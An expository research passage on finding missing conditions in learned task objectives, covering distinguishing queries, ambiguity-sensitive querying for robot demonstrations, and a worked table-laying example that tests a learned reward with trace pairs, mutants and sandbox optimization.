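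When two candidate programs give different outputs for the same input, learning the right output eliminates at least one of them. *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (Jha, 2011) uses the task of turning the last run of 1s in a string of bits into 0s, so that 01101100 becomes 01100000. The rule "clear the last four digits" also fits this example and another of Jha's, in which 10100111 becomes 10100000, so neither example separates the two rules. The input 00000101 does, because the right output is 00000100 and clearing the last four digits gives 00000000.

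*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) recommends these "distinguishing inputs" where checking a whole program against its specification is hard. Someone who lays tables is in much the same position, because they can judge one table-laying but probably not a formula in temporal logic.

#### Which question to ask first

A question that splits the candidates evenly removes half of them whatever the answer, so n candidates need about log₂ n such questions. In *Interactive Program Synthesis*, Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) also consider how plausible each candidate is. One of their scores favours questions for which every possible answer leaves a highly ranked program. The system stops asking questions when none scores above a threshold.

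Of 457 text-editing tasks, only two ended with the wrong program. In 113 others, the system asked at least one question after it already had the right program. The average number of spreadsheet rows a person had to check fell only slightly, from 1.45 to 1.32, but most of these tasks needed just one row anyway. On 77 tasks that involved splitting log files into fields, the average number of user inputs fell from 8.81 to 6.90.

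Le and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which Mayer and colleagues compared ways of involving the user. Asking users about an input on which the two leading programs differed worked much better than giving them English descriptions of the candidate programs.

#### Questions about order

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the method to temporal logic. The learner lists every formula up to a given size that fits the traces labelled so far, picks one, and compares it with the others. If no trace separates two formulas, they express the same rule, and the learner drops one without making a query.

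In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The trace pickup, pickup, delivery satisfies the rule "a delivery follows every pickup" but violates "a delivery follows every pickup before the next pickup." The user rejects that trace, which eliminates the first rule.

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. After ten initial labelled traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more when events could occur in any order, and 2.5 more when an environment limited what could happen. There were up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. The learner always found the target when it compared every competing formula.

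The teacher can also give a hint, such as that something happened in the wrong order, without stating a rule. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Incorrect hints never prevented the learner from finding the target if it used them only to decide which rival formulas to try first. A wrong label, however, permanently eliminates the right formula.

#### Reward machines without a list of events

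*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* uses disagreement queries when the learner isn't told which events matter and can't see the rewards. The learner can only look up what an expert does after a given history. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two histories, the reward machine must be in a different state after each.

A solver first lists machines that fit the short histories. The learner then looks for pairs of longer histories that end in the same place and are treated as equivalent by about half of the machines. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the machines that treat them as equivalent are wrong. The learner can't rule out any machines if the expert acts the same way, because an expert can do the same thing in two different machine states.

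In one test, a robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. Histories of six steps left 1,152 candidate machines. The learner then checked up to 250 pairs at each greater length. By 13 steps, it had narrowed the candidates to 36 in 96.6% of trials, and those 36 were all the same machine with differently named parts. Randomly chosen pairs left an average of 378 candidates.

A small grid can require up to 1,750 pairs, far more than a person would answer. The method instead queries the expert's policy, which requires access to that policy. It also can't detect a rule that never changes what the expert does.

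### Features that vary from one demonstration to the next

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the demonstrations and a list of features instead of a pool of rules. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been concentrating on the coffee.

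Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), modifies maximum entropy IRL by giving each feature its own attention level:

P(trace) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i over the trace, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. Someone who cares about the laptop (θ = 1) but pays it no attention (β = 0) has a product of 0, and so does someone who pays full attention but doesn't care. Both produce the same demonstrations, so collecting more demonstrations doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

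ASQ deals with this in four steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A feature that the person controls should vary little.
2. To decide what counts as little, it simulates demonstrators who attend to the feature and others who ignore it, and compares the real variance with both. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variances.
3. The robot names those features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests demonstrations that focus on them.
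4. The learner gives the named features a high attention level in the new demonstrations and a low one in the original demonstrations. For the other features it does the reverse.

A language model, GPT-5.2, can first remove features that a typical person would consider irrelevant.

Merker and colleagues tested ASQ on a simulated arm that carried a cup. The features were distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table, and the cup's tilt. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot named. With one neglected feature, ASQ learned a better reward than methods that named features at random, whichever feature it was, and came close to a version that was told which feature was neglected. With two neglected features, ASQ still had an advantage, but its size varied. Adding four irrelevant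 objects did not remove the benefit.

Neglecting a feature was not always harmful. When demonstrators ignored height, the learned reward was still good from the start, because movements that scored well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway.

#### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm that held a mug. They knew all four objectives. The robot requested new demonstrations in one of three ways, and the table shows how these changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where the worst and best test traces are 1 apart:

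| What the robot did first | Average change |
| --- | --- |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would do the task | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the question and not the variance test.

The gain depended on the attention levels in step 4. Without them, naming the feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as giving no guidance. When the learner applied them to all three kinds of request, the differences between the requests were no longer statistically significant. But using these attention levels is justified only with information about what the person was attending to, which naming the feature provides.

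People could also misunderstand the wording. When told that the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some demonstrated a normal working distance and others stayed as far away as they could. The standard deviation of the laptop feature rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. A question about a specific trace ("is it acceptable to pass this close?") would have been less ambiguous.

#### A feature that never varied

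ASQ treats low variation as a sign of attention. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that a feature can be underspecified because the training environment holds it constant, but their variance test would classify such a feature as well specified.

Suppose the distance from the laptop has a standard deviation of 2 cm among simulated demonstrators who pay attention to it and 10 cm among those who ignore it. In the ten real demonstrations, the standard deviation is 1 cm because the laptop stands in a corner where the distance can hardly change. If the sample variances follow chi-squared distributions, as Merker and colleagues found approximately, the test favours attention by about 660,000 to one, even though the person may never have noticed the laptop.

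Simulating the demonstrators in the same layouts the real ones used would largely fix this. Both kinds would then vary the distance by about 1 cm, so the odds would be close to even and the learner could treat the feature as unsettled.

### Checking an objective for the table

Suppose a learner watches ten recordings of people laying the table and produces an objective that gives one point for each of the eight pieces on its usual spot, one for placing the large plate before the small plate, and one for keeping the hand clear of the centrepiece, and subtracts 0.1 for each second. The task actually has four rules: the large plate goes down before the small plate, the small plate goes down before the bowl, the fork goes left of the plate, and the hand stays clear of the centrepiece. The plates and bowl stand side by side.

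#### What never varied

If people otherwise choose their order at random, all ten recordings share the three true orders among the plates and bowl, plus an average of 0.6 accidental ones. The fork's position and its distance from the plate also never change. The variance test would classify all of these as well specified and lead to questions about the other 24 or so pairs, which need no rule.

A habit can also pass the variance test. In the 71 real recordings, the fork went down before the spoon 67 times, which gives a variance of 0.05, compared with 0.25 if people had chosen the order by coin toss. For this task, the variance calculation is more useful for listing features that hardly varied and that someone therefore needs to ask about.

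#### Questions for the person

To check a suspected order, the tester reverses that pair in a trace, keeps all the other suspected orders, and asks whether the result is acceptable. The tester drops the suspected order if the answer is yes and confirms it if the answer is no. Two questions confirm that the large plate precedes the small plate and that the small plate precedes the bowl, which together imply that the large plate precedes the bowl. The tester therefore needs two questions plus one for each accidental order. The total is about ten questions after three recordings, five after five recordings, and two or three after ten recordings.

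The tester needs only one question to check the condition on the fork's placement. The tester moves the plate 20 cm to the left, leaves the fork in its usual spot, which is now to the right of the plate, and asks whether this arrangement is acceptable.

To find out whether the rules form a joint requirement, the tester asks, for each of the four rules, whether breaking it would be acceptable if that made the job much quicker. This brings the total to about eight questions after ten recordings, or 15 after three.

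Well-chosen recordings reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a person first places the large plate, small plate and bowl, followed by the other five pieces. The second time, they place those five in the opposite order, followed by the large plate, small plate and bowl. Only the three true orders hold in both recordings, and two questions confirm them. Together, these four traces identify the right set of ordering rules among the 431,723,379 possible sets for eight pieces. Jha and Seshia use a related quantity, the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a teacher who knows the answer needs to identify any rule in a pool. They prove that a common type of synthesizer needs at least that many counterexamples. In practice, a tester could ask the person to lay the table again in as different an order as they would accept.

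Shah and colleagues' program inferred a "fork before spoon" rule. One question about a trace in which the spoon comes first could also have removed that rule, provided that the learner used the answer to decide whether the rule holds instead of counting it as a 72nd recording.

#### Pairs for the objective

Once the tester knows the rules, checking the objective requires no further answers. In the first five pairs below, both traces take equally long:

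| Condition | Trace that meets it | Trace that breaks it | Difference in score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Large plate, then small plate | Small plate, then large plate | +1 | Pass |
| Order | Small plate, then bowl | Bowl, then small plate | 0 | Fail |
| Relation | Fork left of the plate, both in their usual places | Fork right of the plate | +1 | Pass |
| Relation | Plate moved 20 cm left, fork moved with it | Plate moved 20 cm left, fork on its usual spot | −1 | Fail |
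| Hand path | Hand goes around the centrepiece | Hand crosses it | +1 | Pass |
| Conjunction | All four rules | Small plate first, 2 seconds quicker | +0.8 | Pass |
| Conjunction | All four rules | Hand crosses the centrepiece, 12 seconds quicker | −0.2 | Fail |

The objective drops the bowl rule, replaces the fork rule with an absolute position, and gives the centrepiece rule too little weight. Four rules can be broken in 15 combinations. Testing one broken rule at a time is enough if the time savings are additive, but breaking two rules together might allow a shortcut that breaking either one alone does not.

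One pair per row is enough here because the objective is a short formula, but a neural reward model might pass one pair and fail the next. If it passes 59 randomly chosen pairs in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 5% of such pairs. In IsoVRBench, video reward models needed this kind of repeated test.

#### Mutants of one recording

A tester who had never thought about the bowl could still discover the missing rule with mutants, which are altered copies of a recording. If the person in the recording places the large plate, the small plate, the bowl and then the other five pieces, swapping consecutive placements produces seven mutants, and moving one piece 20 cm to the left produces eight more.

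The objective gives a lower score when the plates swap places, but not for the other six swaps. The tester shows those six to the person, who rejects only the one with the bowl before the small plate. The tester has found the missing ordering condition, but had to ask six questions, five of them about harmless changes.

Moving the plate to the far side of the fork lowers the score, but only because the plate has left its usual spot. A mutation score would count this fault as caught, even though the objective still lacks the fork rule. Moving the plate and fork together reveals the problem, because the score falls by two points although the person has no objection. Testers therefore need changes that should leave the score unchanged as well as changes that should lower it.

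### Where the candidates come from

The main objection to all these checks is that someone or something has to propose the condition first. The tester above found the fork problem only because they thought to move the plate. Mutants depend on the list of changes, disagreement queries on the pool of rules, and the variance test on the list of features. If every candidate lacks the drying rule, the candidates never differ on it.

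In Jha and colleagues' program synthesizer, the last remaining program can fit every answer and still be wrong if the library lacks a necessary operation. They therefore end with one query to a "validation oracle", a more demanding check of whether the whole program is correct. A person who can't write the rule down usually can't perform that check.

Roy and Huang instead test the final formula on new random traces, but a test of that kind usually misses conditions that seldom matter.

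The objection is weaker against reward machine inference from raw states, where the learner infers which places matter. In the drying example, a robot that has crossed water goes to a drying tile, while a dry robot on the same tile goes straight to the charger. This difference shows that something in the past matters, even if no one has thought of wetness yet. The approach still needs a limit on the size of the machine and extensive access to the expert. In the patrol task, using all histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs that the machine had to distinguish.

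#### Language models as proposers

Language models could supply candidate conditions, but there is little evidence for this. In ASQ, GPT-5.2 only judged which of eight listed features mattered. The *CodeARC* (2025) benchmark comes closer to testing it. Its language-model agents choose inputs for a hidden function, write candidate functions, and revise them when a testing tool finds a difference. However, the tool can run the hidden function, which isn't possible with a person's intentions.

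A model that proposes conditions can make wrong suggestions, as long as it leaves out few of the person's real conditions. Each wrong suggestion adds at most one question, and one trace that the person accepts can rule out several suggestions at once. Models often omit conditions when they write software specifications, but those results probably understate how useful models would be here, because writing a complete and correct specification is harder than listing things to ask about.

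A language model can probably suggest common conditions, such as stacking large plates under small ones, but it has no basis for suggesting that one household keeps hands away from the centrepiece because it is an heirloom. For rules specific to a household, a list of everything that stayed constant in its recordings is a better source of candidates.

#### Optimizing in a sandbox

A developer can also find candidates by training a robot on the learned objective in a simulator and inspecting what it does. Nobody has to suspect the rule about the plates beforehand, because if putting the small plate down first earns a higher score, the robot will eventually do it.

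Brief optimization may not reveal a missing condition. In the earlier example where the wrong order saves two seconds, a penalty weight of β = 0.1 leads to the wrong order in 6.9% of runs, so someone watching 20 runs would have a 76% chance of seeing it at least once. At β = 0.02, it happens in nearly every run. The developer should therefore optimize harder in the sandbox than they plan to in the real system. They should also vary the layout, because breaking the rule saves no time if the large plate is always nearer.

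People who inspect the result may still miss the fault. In the study by Merker and colleagues, participants who watched the robot act on its learned reward often misidentified the feature it had learned incorrectly, even though the researchers had just reminded them of all four objectives. They saw only one movement each time. A program could help by comparing the optimized traces with the recordings and listing each order or relation that always held in the recordings but no longer does. The person would then only have to say which changes are unacceptable.
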